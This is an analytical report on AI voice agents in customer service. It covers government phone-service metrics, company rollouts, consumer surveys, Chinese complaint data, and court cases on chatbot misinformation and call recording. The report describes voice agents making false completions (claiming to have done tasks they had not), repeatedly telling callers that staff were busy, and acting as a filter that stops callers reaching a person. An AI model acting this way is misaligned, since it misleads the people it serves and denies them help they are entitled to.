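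The IRS's best-known measure, the "level of service", also leaves out calls that went to automated responses and callers who hung up before joining the queue. Suppose 100 people call. The IRS sends 40 to automated responses, 10 hang up early and 50 join the queue, where employees answer 40 of them. The level of service is 80%, although only 40% of callers reached a person. If the IRS then diverts five of the unanswered callers to a voicebot and all five hang up on it, the level of service rises to 89%.

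*Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times Do Not Fully Reflect* (2025), an audit by TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters, shows how much the IRS's phone service figures depend on which lines are counted. For the 2024 filing season, the IRS reported a level of service of 88% and an average wait of 3 minutes, based on 33 main phone lines. Including the 27 other staffed lines lowers the level of service to 63% and raises the average wait to 8 minutes. Another 39 lines, which provide automated services or serve internal purposes, are not counted in any level-of-service figure.

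The inspector general recommended that the IRS publicise the broader figures throughout the year. The IRS refused, saying that the level of service was not meant to show what callers experience and that publicising waiting times for the other lines would confuse the public. The first point is reasonable, but the agency's leaders had cited the level of service to Congress as evidence of better service.

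The IRS is developing a measure of how many calls its employees resolve at the first contact. As TIGTA describes it, the measure would cover only employees, so it would not show whether the voicebots resolve calls. TIGTA doesn't appear to have published an audit of the voicebots.

IRS employees also fall short fairly often. In fiscal 2024, they transferred about a third of calls to another employee at least once without resolving them, although some of those transfers were necessary. Auditors listened to 200 recorded calls from early 2025 and judged that 52 callers (26%) had not received good service, according to the Journal of Accountancy. With 200 calls, the margin of error is about six percentage points. The 26% can't be compared with the 83% of voicebot calls that the bots didn't complete, because poor service from a person and a transfer from a bot are different outcomes. For a fair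 comparison, auditors would need to listen to both kinds of call and judge them by the same criteria.

Resolution rates are unreliable when the records behind them are wrong. According to IRS data, collection staff resolved 46% of their text chats with taxpayers in 2023 and 2024. But MeriTalk reports that the same data showed some employees handling as many as 603 chats at once on a system that allows three. The auditors concluded that they couldn't rely on the numbers.

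### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In the best-known company case, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer incoming calls. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank staff, disputed this. It said that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones to cope. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

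The bank reversed the cuts in August. It said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 jobs were not redundant. It apologised to the employees and let them choose between keeping their jobs, moving to another role and leaving. According to the union, the bank also conceded that it had not properly considered a rise in calls over several months.

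Both sides could have been right about the calls. If a bot took 2,000 calls a week while growing demand added 3,000, staff would be busier even though the bot was working. To measure the bot's effect, the bank would have needed an estimate of how many calls would have reached staff without it. Researchers made such an estimate for the Chinese telecom company that replaced its phone menu.

Even if the figure the bank gave staff was right, it does not seem enough by itself to justify cutting 45 jobs. At 10 minutes each, 2,000 calls take 333 hours, which is a full week's work for about nine people on 38 hours. If representatives spend 60% of their paid time on calls, the work would fill about 15 jobs. Each call would have to last 51 minutes to fill all the paid hours of 45 people. The bank may have expected the bot to take more calls later, or the 45 may have had other duties.

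The case provides little evidence about the bot's quality. The bank reversed the job cuts but did not announce that the bot had failed, and the dispute was not about wrong answers or failed transactions. The bank's known error was making permanent redundancies based on an early estimate of calls saved, before it knew whether total demand was stable.

### Two unnamed failures

McKinsey describes two cases in more detail than companies usually allow, but names neither organisation. McKinsey sells advice on how to introduce such systems, so it benefits when readers conclude that better planning prevents failure.

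In the first case, a global financial technology company tried to automate its customer service completely. Satisfaction fell and complaints rose, though McKinsey doesn't say by how much. Callers found the system unsympathetic and repetitive. It misunderstood what they wanted, made poor judgements and offered little help with unusual problems.

The description might suggest Klarna, the Swedish payments company, but it could fit others, and counting the unnamed company and Klarna as two failures risks counting one company twice. Klarna is weak evidence about phone lines in any case, because the assistant it promoted in 2024 as doing the work of 700 people answered text chats. The company's later return to hiring people for customer service therefore mainly concerns chat.

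In the second case, a healthcare organisation was evaluating a vendor's plan to automate 80–90% of its customer service interactions within 24 months. A single conversational system would replace the phone menu and the chat service, identify what callers wanted, and connect to billing and customer records. The design covered the main reasons for calling but neglected unusual cases, compliance rules, records of past calls and the limits of the organisation's systems.

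As a result, the system could handle simple queries, but incoming calls were often emotional and covered several topics. It also lost track of context, failed to allow for regional differences and recovered badly from its own mistakes. McKinsey does not make clear how far the plan got. The word "evaluating" suggests a proposal or a trial, but the account also refers to calls the organisation "actually received". McKinsey also does not say what share of interactions the system automated, so the result cannot be compared with the promised 80–90%.

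McKinsey traces both failures to several causes. Managers began by asking how many calls they could keep away from staff instead of which calls a voice agent could handle well. Designers reduced conversation to a flow chart with no way to recover from a misunderstanding. Companies added the agent on top of their existing systems without making anyone responsible for it after launch or setting up a clear process for passing callers to a person. Callers who had bad memories of phone menus distrusted the agent from the start.

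This is a good reason to connect the agent to customer, billing and order systems before launch, with the ability to change records as well as read them. This would help with the common frustration of an agent that understands a request but can't act on it. It would also make errors more harmful, so a company might start with changes that are easy to reverse.

### Which cases become public

None of these organisations disclosed its problems voluntarily. A senator requested the Social Security audit, an office with a duty to represent taxpayers published the 17% figure, a union took Commonwealth Bank to a tribunal, and McKinsey's clients or contacts stayed anonymous. A private company without a union could have had the same trouble as the bank and extended its temporary staff's contracts without disclosing it.

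Vendors publicise successes by asking their most satisfied customers for permission to quote them, and the resulting figures usually have no outside check. Of the 2026 results described so far, the Social Security line comes closest to an independently confirmed success. Auditors confirmed that more callers got through and that waits fell, but not that the bot solved callers' problems.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from such cases because the number of live systems is uncertain. Two public reversals would be much more worrying if 20 companies had installed voice agents than if 20,000 had. McKinsey says that large-scale use "remains rare and difficult to sustain" and that most projects are still pilots, but it gives no count.

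The cases are more useful for suggesting questions to ask before a launch. Commonwealth Bank's managers could have asked how many calls would have come in without the bot. The SSA could still send its survey to people who spoke only to the bot, and the IRS could find out how many callers who disconnected called back the same week.

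## Customer surveys and complaint statistics

Company records show what callers did, but not whether they wanted to deal with a machine. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, most people said they wanted a person, or at least the option of one, though in one large survey half also said that AI made customer service easier. Few of the surveys asked specifically about voice agents, and questions about "AI", "chatbots" or "automation" also draw answers about text chat and old phone menus.

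Official complaint statistics are even less specific. The China Consumers Association reported in August 2026 that complaints about AI customer service had increased, but its announcement did not say how many there were.

### Surveys by independent organisations

The National Customer Rage Survey grew out of research for the White House in 1976. For the 2025 edition, a consulting company and Arizona State University surveyed 1,000 people in the US online, according to AZ Big Media. Chain Drug Review's *Customers are angrier than ever, new survey shows* reports that 77% of them had experienced a problem as customers, and that many found service systems harder to navigate than ever. Scott Broetzmann, who heads the consulting company, said people were partly upset because buying things felt much easier than getting help with them, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *American customers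 are madder than ever* (2025). This complaint applies to understaffed phone lines as much as to AI.

*Keeping Customers Satisfied Makes Good Financial Sense*, by the business research group The Conference Board, names automated systems as US consumers' biggest source of dissatisfaction with customer service, except among people under 35. But "automated systems" presumably include phone menus, which voice agents are meant to replace.

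In British figures published by the polling company YouGov in April 2025, only 1% of people preferred chatbots, although 18% used them. YouGov suggests that companies are pushing many people into channels they would not choose. But only 1% preferred social media, where an employee may well write the reply, and 11% used it. Respondents seem to have been naming their favourite channel, most often email (33%) or the phone (31%). Someone who likes email best may still be content to ask a chatbot when a parcel will arrive.

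Customers' choice of channel also depends on why they are making contact. In spring 2026, the Contact Centre Management Association (CCMA), a UK industry body, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 adults. For routine matters, 48% chose email and 41% the phone, but 55% chose the phone for complex matters and 68% for urgent ones, according to CXM's *Britain's Favourite Way to Complain Is No Longer a Phone Call*. People therefore seem to prefer the phone for the problems that a voice agent is least likely to solve.

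The consumer organisation Which? asked more than 3,000 people in the UK about contacting companies in four sectors, and about one in five were unhappy with their most recent experience. This is a useful baseline for surveys of voice agents because the question covered customer service of every kind. If a survey found that a fifth of callers were unhappy with a voice agent, that would not be evidence that AI was the cause.

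Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026. Half said their interactions were easier when companies used generative AI, and 87% said it was essential for those companies to offer a way to reach a human. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% held both views (50 + 87 − 100). Gartner has some commercial interest in the subject because it sells advice to companies that run contact centres, but this result does not particularly favour either side of the argument about AI.

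### Surveys by companies with something to sell

Qualtrics, which sells software for measuring customers' opinions, announced that 95% of UK consumers would rather avoid chatbots. *95% of UK Consumers Would Rather Avoid Chatbots* reports that 5% of respondents would *prefer* to use an automated assistant, so the other 95% could include people who don't mind either way. Home of Direct Commerce's *AI cynicism threatens loyalty* reports that 80% of respondents in the same survey said they had not recently used AI for customer service, so many were probably describing what they expected rather than what they had experienced.

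AnswerConnect has the opposite commercial interest, because it sells answering services staffed by people. It commissioned a survey of 6,000 adults in October 2025, and 83% said they would rather speak to a real person than to AI when contacting a business. The survey statement didn't mention a queue or the outcome of the call, so respondents didn't have to weigh their preference against a longer wait or a worse result.

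US customers gave more mixed answers when the consultant Shep Hyken surveyed them in 2026. According to Hospitality Net's *Ten AI Customer Service Statistics for 2026*, 49% were more comfortable with AI support, but 68% still preferred human agents when problems arose.

*Australians shun AI customer service for human help* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a survey by the communications software company Twilio, in which 83% of Australian respondents said they try to get past an AI agent to a human representative. They spend an average of 101 seconds doing so, while an AI interaction saves 63 seconds. The difference of 38 seconds may not be a net loss, because the two figures may not describe the same contacts. A customer who insists on a person hasn't let the AI finish, and so hasn't saved the 63 seconds. If the times are respondents' own estimates, they are also likely to be rough, because time spent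 arguing with a machine can feel much longer than it is.

Opinion surveys about AI calls all assume that people know when they have dealt with AI. Invoca, which sells software for handling sales calls, surveyed 693 US consumers in May 2026, and ZDNet Korea's *"상담원, 사람인 줄 알았는데 AI"…소비자 3명 중 2명은 속는다* (2026) reports in its headline that two in three mistake AI for a person. If that is even roughly right, people's answers about AI leave out some of the best AI calls, because the callers thought they were talking to a person. AI is easier to recognise when it fails, so these surveys may make voice agents look worse than they are.

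### The Parloa poll

In spring 2026, the polling company Propeller Insights surveyed 1,001 US adults online for Parloa, which sells AI customer service agents. All had dealt with a company's customer service in the previous 12 months. The results are unweighted, according to Parloa's *Consumer Patience Index 2026* (2026), meaning nobody adjusted them to match the age or income of the US population.

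When respondents named their top frustration, 25.9% chose talking to a bot that doesn't understand them and 22.8% chose long hold times. Being transferred several times (13.4%) and having to repeat information (12.2%) came next. Parloa (2026) concludes in its press release that comprehension fails more often than speed or availability. The top two answers are too close to support that conclusion, because they differ by 3.1 percentage points and the margin of error on that difference would be about 4.3 points even in a random sample of this size.

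Some 85% of respondents said they were very or somewhat likely to embrace an automated system that resolved their issue nine times out of ten. Hardly any of them can have used one that reliable, since only 6.7% said that phone menus consistently resolved their needs, and the US tax authority's voicebots completed 17% of their calls in early 2026. Respondents were predicting how they would treat a much better product, and it is easy to be generous about a hypothetical system. The result still suggests that most of them have not ruled out automation on principle.

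In another question, respondents chose whether to get faster automated help "with minor accuracy trade-offs" or "wait longer for a human to ensure my issue is resolved". Two thirds (66.6%) chose to wait. The options differ in who helps, how long it takes and whether the problem gets solved, so the answers can't show which of these mattered.

Parloa also describes some results differently in its two documents.

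| Subject | Parloa, report | Parloa, press release |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating information | 60.1% will do it only once | 60.1% will do it at most twice |
| Yelling at automation to reach a person | 61.2% have done it | 43.9% of the 53.6% who bypassed a system, or about 24% of everyone |
| Cancelling a subscription after bad service | 44.1% | 32% |
| The 85% result | Would keep using automation that consistently solved their problems | Very or somewhat likely to embrace a system that resolves nine issues in ten |

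The 61.2% may be the sum of the share who yelled and the 17% who swore. Both are percentages of those who had bypassed a system, not of all respondents. The differences don't affect the two top frustrations, but they are a reason to treat any single figure from the poll as approximate.

Several of the poll's questions group chatbots with phone menus, so the answers reflect people's patience with the systems that voice agents replace at least as much as their patience with voice agents.

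### China's complaint figures

Consumer associations across China received 985,928 complaints in the first half of 2026, 1.01% fewer than a year earlier. When the national association published the totals on 5 August, it said complaints involving AI customer service or general-purpose AI had "有所增多" (increased somewhat). China News Service reported this wording that day in *上半年中国消协组织为消费者挽回经济损失4.47亿元* (卢, 2026), as did 人民日报 (People's Daily) the next day in *AI客服承诺不实、人工客服接入困难 中消协回应* (2026).

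Other outlets made the increase sound larger when they repeated the news. The technology site IT之家 (2026) called it significant and China Daily's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026) called it notable, but neither added a number. IT之家 also described a test by a Beijing TV reporter, who rang a short-video platform and heard the AI say repeatedly that human staff were busy.

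The most misleading version is *2026年上半年全国消协组织受理投诉情况分析显示——AI客服成消费投诉新热点* (2026), from the newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报). It states that after-sales service accounted for 26.79% of all complaints, then adds that the problems centred on AI customer service. A reader could easily conclude that AI caused about 264,000 complaints. In the earlier reports, the same list of problems describes only the complaints about AI, however many there were.

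China's market regulators, who take complaints separately and in far greater numbers, received 20.366 million in 2025, of which 26.3% concerned after-sales service, according to 环球网's *2025年消费者投诉举报呈现十大特点*. After-sales service had already been their largest category for three years running, so a share of 26.79% in 2026 is not a sign of a new problem with AI.

The associations sort complaints by the kind of problem, such as after-sales service or contracts, and by the product or service involved. Complaints about AI customer service can fall into many of these categories. 人民日报 discusses them under internet services, which drew 122,922 complaints (12.47%), but that figure isn't an upper limit on complaints about AI customer service, because a customer who rings about a broken door lock and can't get past the AI may well be counted under household electronics. The complaints about "general-purpose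 AI" also include some about public chatbots, unconnected to any company's phone line, that gave bad advice about matters such as airline refunds. Only one of the three cases that China Daily recounts clearly involved a phone call.

All these percentages are shares of complaints. To learn whether AI service is getting worse, the associations would have to divide the complaints about it by the number of enquiries that AI handles. If AI handled twice as many enquiries and complaints about it rose by half, each enquiry would be 25% less likely to lead to a complaint. Researchers could calculate such a rate for the Chinese telecom company only because they had its call records.

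A search found no comparable counts of complaints about AI customer service from regulators or ombudsmen in the UK, the US, Australia or the EU. Totals for all complaints are a poor substitute, because they depend on how easy it is to complain. Latvia's Consumer Rights Protection Centre received 4,116 complaints and submissions in the first half of 2026, 50.7% more than a year earlier, and attributes the rise to greater awareness of consumer rights and easier digital filing.

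Voice agents may increase the number of recorded complaints. In the Chinese city of Zhengzhou, the regulator's consumer hotline now uses a voice agent that answers when the queue is long, drafts a record of the complaint and transfers callers who ask for a person. Employees check every record. According to *受理群众咨询 登记投诉举报 12315热线智能座席上线* (李, 2026), the agent had taken more than 20,000 calls since a trial began in August 2026. If some of those callers would otherwise have hung up in the queue, recorded complaints in Zhengzhou will rise even if local businesses treat their customers no worse.

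### People who give up

A problem that a voice agent fails to resolve enters official complaint counts only if the caller finds another organisation and explains everything again. Many people don't even complain to the company. In the Qualtrics survey, a third of UK consumers said nothing directly to the company after a bad experience, and 17% of Parloa's respondents told nobody.

经济日报 quotes people in the industry who say some companies use AI as an "invisible filter". They say customers who persist reach a person while the others give up, which improves the company's complaint figures and lowers its costs. The newspaper acknowledges that it has no statistics on this. Its evidence is the experience of a woman in Beijing who asked for a person many times without success, then reached one within five seconds of saying she would complain to the regulator.

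If systems do detect such threats, complaint counts omit both the most determined callers, who get help before they need to complain, and the least determined, who give up. They also omit callers who have had a false completion until those callers notice the mistake. A fall in complaints could therefore mean that a voice agent has improved, or that it is making more callers give up.

### Dislike of AI or of unsolved problems

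Most surveys can't show whether people dislike automation itself or being left with an unsolved problem and no way to reach a person, because respondents have usually experienced these together.

Gartner surveyed customers who were unwilling to use AI and asked what might change their minds. The most common answer was the ability to switch to a human if needed. This suggests that customers who gave this answer expect the machine to fail and fear getting stuck, rather than object to any conversation with a machine.

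Across its whole sample, Gartner (2026) found that about three times as many customers had used an outside tool such as ChatGPT in their most recent service interaction as had used a company's own chatbot. Use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots had not changed significantly since 2022. Among customers who use generative AI, 58% had let it complete a task for them. Many people, then, are willing to take a service problem to an AI they have chosen themselves.

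This evidence has limits, partly because people have less reason to resent ChatGPT, which can explain how to reset a router but can't refuse a refund. Parloa's poll also found the opposite pattern, with 18% of respondents starting with chat or an AI assistant and 9.6% with ChatGPT or a similar tool. The 18% probably includes people who use live chat with an employee, and the poll covered only where people start, not every tool they use, but the two surveys differ enough to make the "three times" figure uncertain.

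Bad experiences with chatbots seem to have a lasting effect. Only 27% of respondents to Gartner (2026) would be willing to try a chatbot again after a negative experience. This fits the idea that failure causes much of the dislike, but the evidence would be stronger if Gartner had also asked how many people would ring a company again after a bad call with an employee.

Some dislike of machines probably remains even when they work. In experiments described by the University of Alberta, people rated the same service lower if they believed a bot had provided it. In Parloa's poll, fewer than half (44%) said they cared only about the result, not whether AI or a human delivered it. But when Kagan and colleagues made a chatbot and a person equally effective, about half the participants chose each, as one would expect if people had no preference. Unsolved problems and blocked access therefore seem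 to explain more of the hostility in surveys than dislike of AI itself does.

A pollster could test whether customers' ratings of a call depend more on who answers or on whether the problem is solved. The survey would describe the same call in four versions, with either a person or an AI answering and the problem either solved or not, and each respondent would rate one version. If the ratings depended mostly on whether the problem was solved, companies would have good reason to work on resolution before trying to make the voice sound more human.

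### Older and disabled callers

The Conference Board's exception for people under 35 suggests that automated systems bother older customers more. Older customers may find the systems harder to use, or they may call about more difficult problems. They may also dislike phone menus. When the Chinese telecom company replaced its menu with a voice system, complaints fell most among older customers, so a voice agent may suit some people who tell pollsters they dislike automation.

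In an analysis of AI in telecoms, Which? warns that greater reliance on chatbots could lead providers to cut human support, which would hurt vulnerable customers and anyone who isn't confident with digital technology. It also sees a benefit for customers who can settle a problem without ringing. Both points are arguments about possible effects, not survey results.

Survey results for disabled callers are harder to find. Online polls such as Parloa's probably miss many of the people who depend most on the phone, because someone who can't manage a company's website is unlikely to fill in a web questionnaire. Every commercial recogniser that Alsayegh and Masood tested failed on the speech of people with severe dysarthria, but this group is too small to affect the percentages in a sample of 1,001. To find out how they fare with voice agents, a pollster would have to recruit them separately and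 let them answer in whatever way they find easiest.

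## Documented harm to callers: court cases, enforcement and incidents

Surveys and complaint totals show that many callers are unhappy, but rarely show how a bad call harmed them. Court files and reported incidents are better evidence of harm, though they are few and cover some harms much better than others. The lawsuits over AI on the phone mostly concern recording callers without their consent. The leading ruling on wrong answers concerns text chat, and the clearest account of a caller who could not get past a voice agent comes from a stroke patient in Britain.

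### Five kinds of harm

A voice agent can give wrong information that the caller acts on, or claim to have done something it has not (a false completion). It can keep a caller from reaching a person in time. Its supplier can record or analyse the caller's voice unlawfully. The agent can also give someone other than the customer access to the customer's account.

| Harm | Best evidence | Phone or text |
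|---|---|---|
| Wrong information the caller relied on | *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in 2024 | Text chat |
| False completion | Tests with simulated callers | Phone, simulated |
| No way to reach a person | Stroke patient and an AI receptionist, reported in 2026 | Phone |
| Unlawful recording or use of the voice | *Taylor v. ConverseNow* and *Ambriz v. Google* | Phone |
| Disclosure of an account to the wrong person | Indirect, from tests of identity checks | Phone, simulated |

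Only the Air Canada case ended in a decision against a company. Judges in the two recording suits have ruled on whether the claims may continue, but not on whether anyone broke the law. The searches for this table did not cover real cases of false completion or of disclosure to the wrong person, so such cases may well exist.

### Wrong information: *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the airline's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" linked to a page that excluded requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week, but the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air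 Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, interpreted this, in his own words, as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He rejected the argument because the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

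The legal claim was negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care and negligently made a false or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost something as a result. Air Canada disputed the reliance, pointing out that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website over another, or why they should have to check one against the other.

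The airline also relied on its contract terms but never submitted them to the tribunal, so this defence failed. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a clearly worded term, submitted as evidence, could protect a company.

Most of the award was C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. The rest was interest and fees. The two tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, a total of C$1,640.36, but the tribunal used C$1,630.36, so Moffatt seems to have received C$10 too little.

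The tribunal's reasoning should also apply to phone calls, since a voice agent represents the company at least as clearly as a web page does. One search found no later ruling on this point, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind courts.

A caller would also find it harder to prove what the agent said. Moffatt had a screenshot, and an Air Canada employee who saw it admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Moffatt had also phoned the airline on the day of the first booking, and a human representative said each flight would cost about C$380. The tribunal had no evidence of whether the representative said anything about late applications. The company usually holds the only recording of a phone call. When deciding the price of the fare, Rivers was prepared to assume that evidence the airline failed to produce would not have helped it. A caller could ask another tribunal to treat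 a missing recording in the same way.

### False completions

The five parts of negligent misrepresentation seem to fit a false completion too. If a retailer's voice agent says it has changed a delivery address when it has not, as happened with a simulated caller in one test, the statement is false and the caller has good reason to rely on it. The evidence could be better than in Moffatt's case, because the call recording would contain the false statement and the order system's log would show that the address was not changed. But the company holds both records, and the caller may not know to ask for them.

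The delay before the caller notices makes the loss worse. Someone who cancels a subscription by phone may not learn that the cancellation failed until their next bank statement, when the refund deadline may have passed. Each loss is likely to be small, perhaps a month's fee or a trip to fetch a parcel, and few people would go to court over it.

### Patients who could not get past the AI

A 71-year-old British woman said that after a stroke she tried five times to book a doctor's appointment but could not get past her practice's AI receptionist, which could not understand her. The practice later stopped using the system. Corbeels (2026) relays the account from the BBC and an opinion piece by Tomas Gorny in *AI Receptionist Risks for Small Businesses*, and adds that the reporting doesn't establish how often such failures happened or whether they affected other patients.

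Other reports from the same weeks describe similar problems. Patients in Rotherham, in northern England, told the local health watchdog that a phone receptionist called EMMA struggled with Yorkshire accents, and some went to the practice in person instead (Tech Times UK, *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents*, 2026). Landymore (2026), in *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor*, reports that some UK patients gave up on seeing a doctor. The three articles appeared within 11 days and may draw on the same complaints, so they may not describe separate incidents.

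These accounts are consistent with tests showing that speech recognisers make more errors with aphasia and dysarthria, both of which a stroke can cause. It is unclear from the reports whether the stroke affected this patient's speech. But the illness that makes someone call a doctor can also make their speech harder for the software to recognise, and a practice that tests the system only with healthy staff would miss this.

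Persisting with the AI also does the most harm on medical calls. In the earlier example, where a failed attempt cost an extra $20, the agent should have transferred any call that it had less than a 75% chance of solving. If a failed attempt means a missed appointment that does $1,000 of harm, the threshold rises above 99%. Hardly any agent could meet that threshold, certainly not after the caller had already failed to get through four times.

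Gorny, who runs the business-communications company Nextiva, argues that the stroke patient's case does not make AI receptionists a bad idea in general. Gorny has a commercial reason to say so, but doctors' phone lines were a bottleneck before AI, and patients who gave up in a queue were rarely reported. To find out whether EMMA made access better or worse, the practices would need to know how many callers failed to get an appointment before and after EMMA was introduced, and how many of those callers were older or had trouble speaking.

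The same problem can arise when a customer needs to stop a fraudulent payment or report a service failure. Corbeels says customers may also need a person when they dispute a charge or cancel a service, but gives no cases.

### Is the supplier listening in?

Most companies buy their voice agents from a supplier, whose servers receive the call. The issue in the US lawsuits is whether this makes the supplier an eavesdropper. The plaintiffs rely mainly on the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 law that lets callers claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss. A supplier that unlawfully recorded 10,000 calls could owe $50 million, so lawyers bring these cases even when nobody has lost money.

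Section 631 of the act prohibits tapping a phone line, learning the contents of a call in transit without everyone's consent, and using information obtained in either way. It exempts the parties to the call. Two older California cases show how courts have applied this exemption. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own phone conversation. The court held that this was not eavesdropping because the other person knew he was listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), someone secretly listened to a call between a man and his ex-wife at her request. The court held that this could violate the act. The dispute about voice agents is whether the supplier is more like the tape recorder in *Rogers* or the listener in *Ribas*.

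Judges have used two main tests to decide whether a supplier is an outsider to its client's calls. Under the "extension" test, a supplier that handles calls only for its client is a tool of the client, like a tape recorder, but it becomes an outsider if it uses the calls for its own purposes. Under the "capability" test, being able to use them that way is enough. Supporters of the capability test argue that section 631 bans using information in a separate clause, which would be redundant if the ban on listening already required proof of use.

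*Taylor v. ConverseNow* concerns a voice agent that takes restaurant orders rather than support calls, but it raises the same legal question. Eliza Taylor called a Domino's in Delano, California, and an automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's. She gave her name, address and credit card number. According to her complaint, nobody told her that ConverseNow, which supplied the software, was receiving the call on its own servers. The company says it processes millions of conversations a month and learns from them, and its employees sometimes listen in to help with complicated orders.

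In the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Susan Illston of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected ConverseNow's argument that Domino's had made it a party to the call by routing the call to it. She reasoned that customers ring Domino's and believe they are talking to Domino's. ConverseNow's argument has some force, since no Domino's employee was on the line for it to overhear. But Illston adopted the capability test, under which a vendor is a third party if it is able to use the calls for its own purposes. She treated ConverseNow as a third party, citing its own statements that it uses calls to improve its products.

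Section 632 of the act bans recording confidential conversations without everyone's consent, and the company argued there was no privacy interest in "pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Taylor's complaint was about her card details, which the judge accepted could make the call confidential. At this stage a court must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Taylor has not yet proved any of them. A search found no later developments in the case.

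*Ambriz v. Google* concerns customer support calls. Google's contact-centre software can talk to callers as a "virtual agent", or listen to a human representative's calls and suggest replies. The original plaintiff had called the phone company Verizon. Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Dismisses Complaint Accusing Google of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls* (2024) describes the allegation that the software kept recording and analysing the call after a transfer to a person. The software may therefore still monitor a caller who asks for a human representative.

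A judge dismissed the first version of the suit in June 2024 because section 631 exempts telephone companies and their agents, but allowed a later version to proceed in February 2025. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) sets out Google's four defences. Google argued first that it was not an unauthorised third party, but the court found that Google's terms allow it to use call data if the client agrees, which is enough under the capability test. Google also argued that software is not a "person", that it did not intercept calls in transit, and that the law did not clearly cover mobile phones. The court held that a corporation is legally a person, that the software allegedly analysed calls as they happened, and that a smartphone is a telephone.

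Google has since asked the court to dismiss a third amended complaint. The plaintiffs argue that Google needed its own consent and cannot rely on the privacy policies of the companies that people called, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026). MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026) reports that Google replied on 10 September that the plaintiffs had made "striking concessions". A search found no decision on the request.

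The capability test is harsh on suppliers, because almost any company that receives a recording could in principle use it. But courts have rejected claims where the supplier only stored the data, or where the plaintiff did not explain what else the supplier could do with it. A contract that bars the supplier from using recordings for its own purposes should help in court. It would also stop the supplier from training speech recognisers on those calls. That would be worse for callers, because recognisers do worst with accents and speech conditions that are scarce in training data, and real support calls are one place to find them. Asking callers for permission would allow the training and remove most of the legal problem.

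### Where the courts disagree

Other rulings concern software that records or analyses calls between people. They still matter for voice agents because they interpret the same or similar laws.

| Case | What the software does | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* | Takes restaurant orders by phone | August 2025: claims may proceed |
| *Valencia v. Invoca* | Analyses calls to companies | November 2025: claims may proceed |
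| *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* | Transcribes and analyses calls to dentists | January 2026: federal claim dismissed |
| *Guerra v. Papa John's* | Records calls to a staffed call centre | June 2026: judgment for the companies |
| *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* | Takes restaurant orders by phone | July 2026: suit filed |
| *Ambriz v. Google* | Talks to support callers and assists staff | September 2026: request to dismiss pending |

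*Valencia* and *Lisota* had different outcomes mainly because the plaintiffs relied on different laws. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, explain that the California claim against Invoca in *Valencia* went ahead under the capability test. In *Lisota*, the Illinois case, the plaintiff sued only under the federal Wiretap Act, which exempts a communications provider acting in the ordinary course of its business. The supplier, RingCentral, sells an "AI-powered" phone service, so the judge considered transcription and analysis part of that service. The judge accepted that secret listening was enough of an injury to sue over, and allowed the plaintiff to file again.

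The *Guerra* ruling depended on the call centre's phone equipment. Section 632.7 of the California act bans recording calls between landline, mobile and cordless phones without consent, whether or not the calls are confidential. The call centre's staff answered on computers that carried calls over the internet. Daily Journal's *Federal judge limits California call-recording law to traditional phones* (2026) reports that the judge found the wording unambiguous and held that such calls fall outside the section. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026), written by lawyers for companies facing these suits, calls this a "powerful shield" but still advises a clear recording notice at the start of every call.

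Callers' protection under section 632.7 now depends, oddly, on equipment they cannot see. *Guerra* could also decide the newest case, *Thompson*. Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026) report in *The Wave Continues to Build* that this suit against SoundHound relies on section 632.7 and alleges that the company's servers, which are not landlines either, answer calls to several restaurant chains. But *Thompson* is in a California state court, which does not have to follow a federal judge's reading of state law. Taylor's claims use sections 631 and 632, so *Guerra* does not directly affect them.

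Farley and Saladrigas warn that telling callers "this call may be recorded" might not cover a supplier that analyses the conversation as it happens, if nobody mentions the supplier.

Some lawsuits concern the collection of callers' voice data. *Domino's Illegally Captures Illinois Customers' Voiceprints During Calls, Class Action Says*, from the website ClassAction.org, describes a claim that ConverseNow's software collected voiceprints from callers to at least 57 Domino's restaurants without consent. A voiceprint is a set of measurements that can identify a speaker. Illinois has restricted companies' use of such data since 2008. A leaked voiceprint could do lasting harm because callers can't replace their voices as they would a stolen credit card.

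### Accounts and the wrong caller

An agent has to verify a caller's identity before giving them access to an account. If it makes a mistake, it may give a stranger the customer's details or money, or prevent the real customer from using their own account. Identity checks often failed in EVA-Bench's simulated calls, but the test did not measure how often an agent would accept the wrong person.

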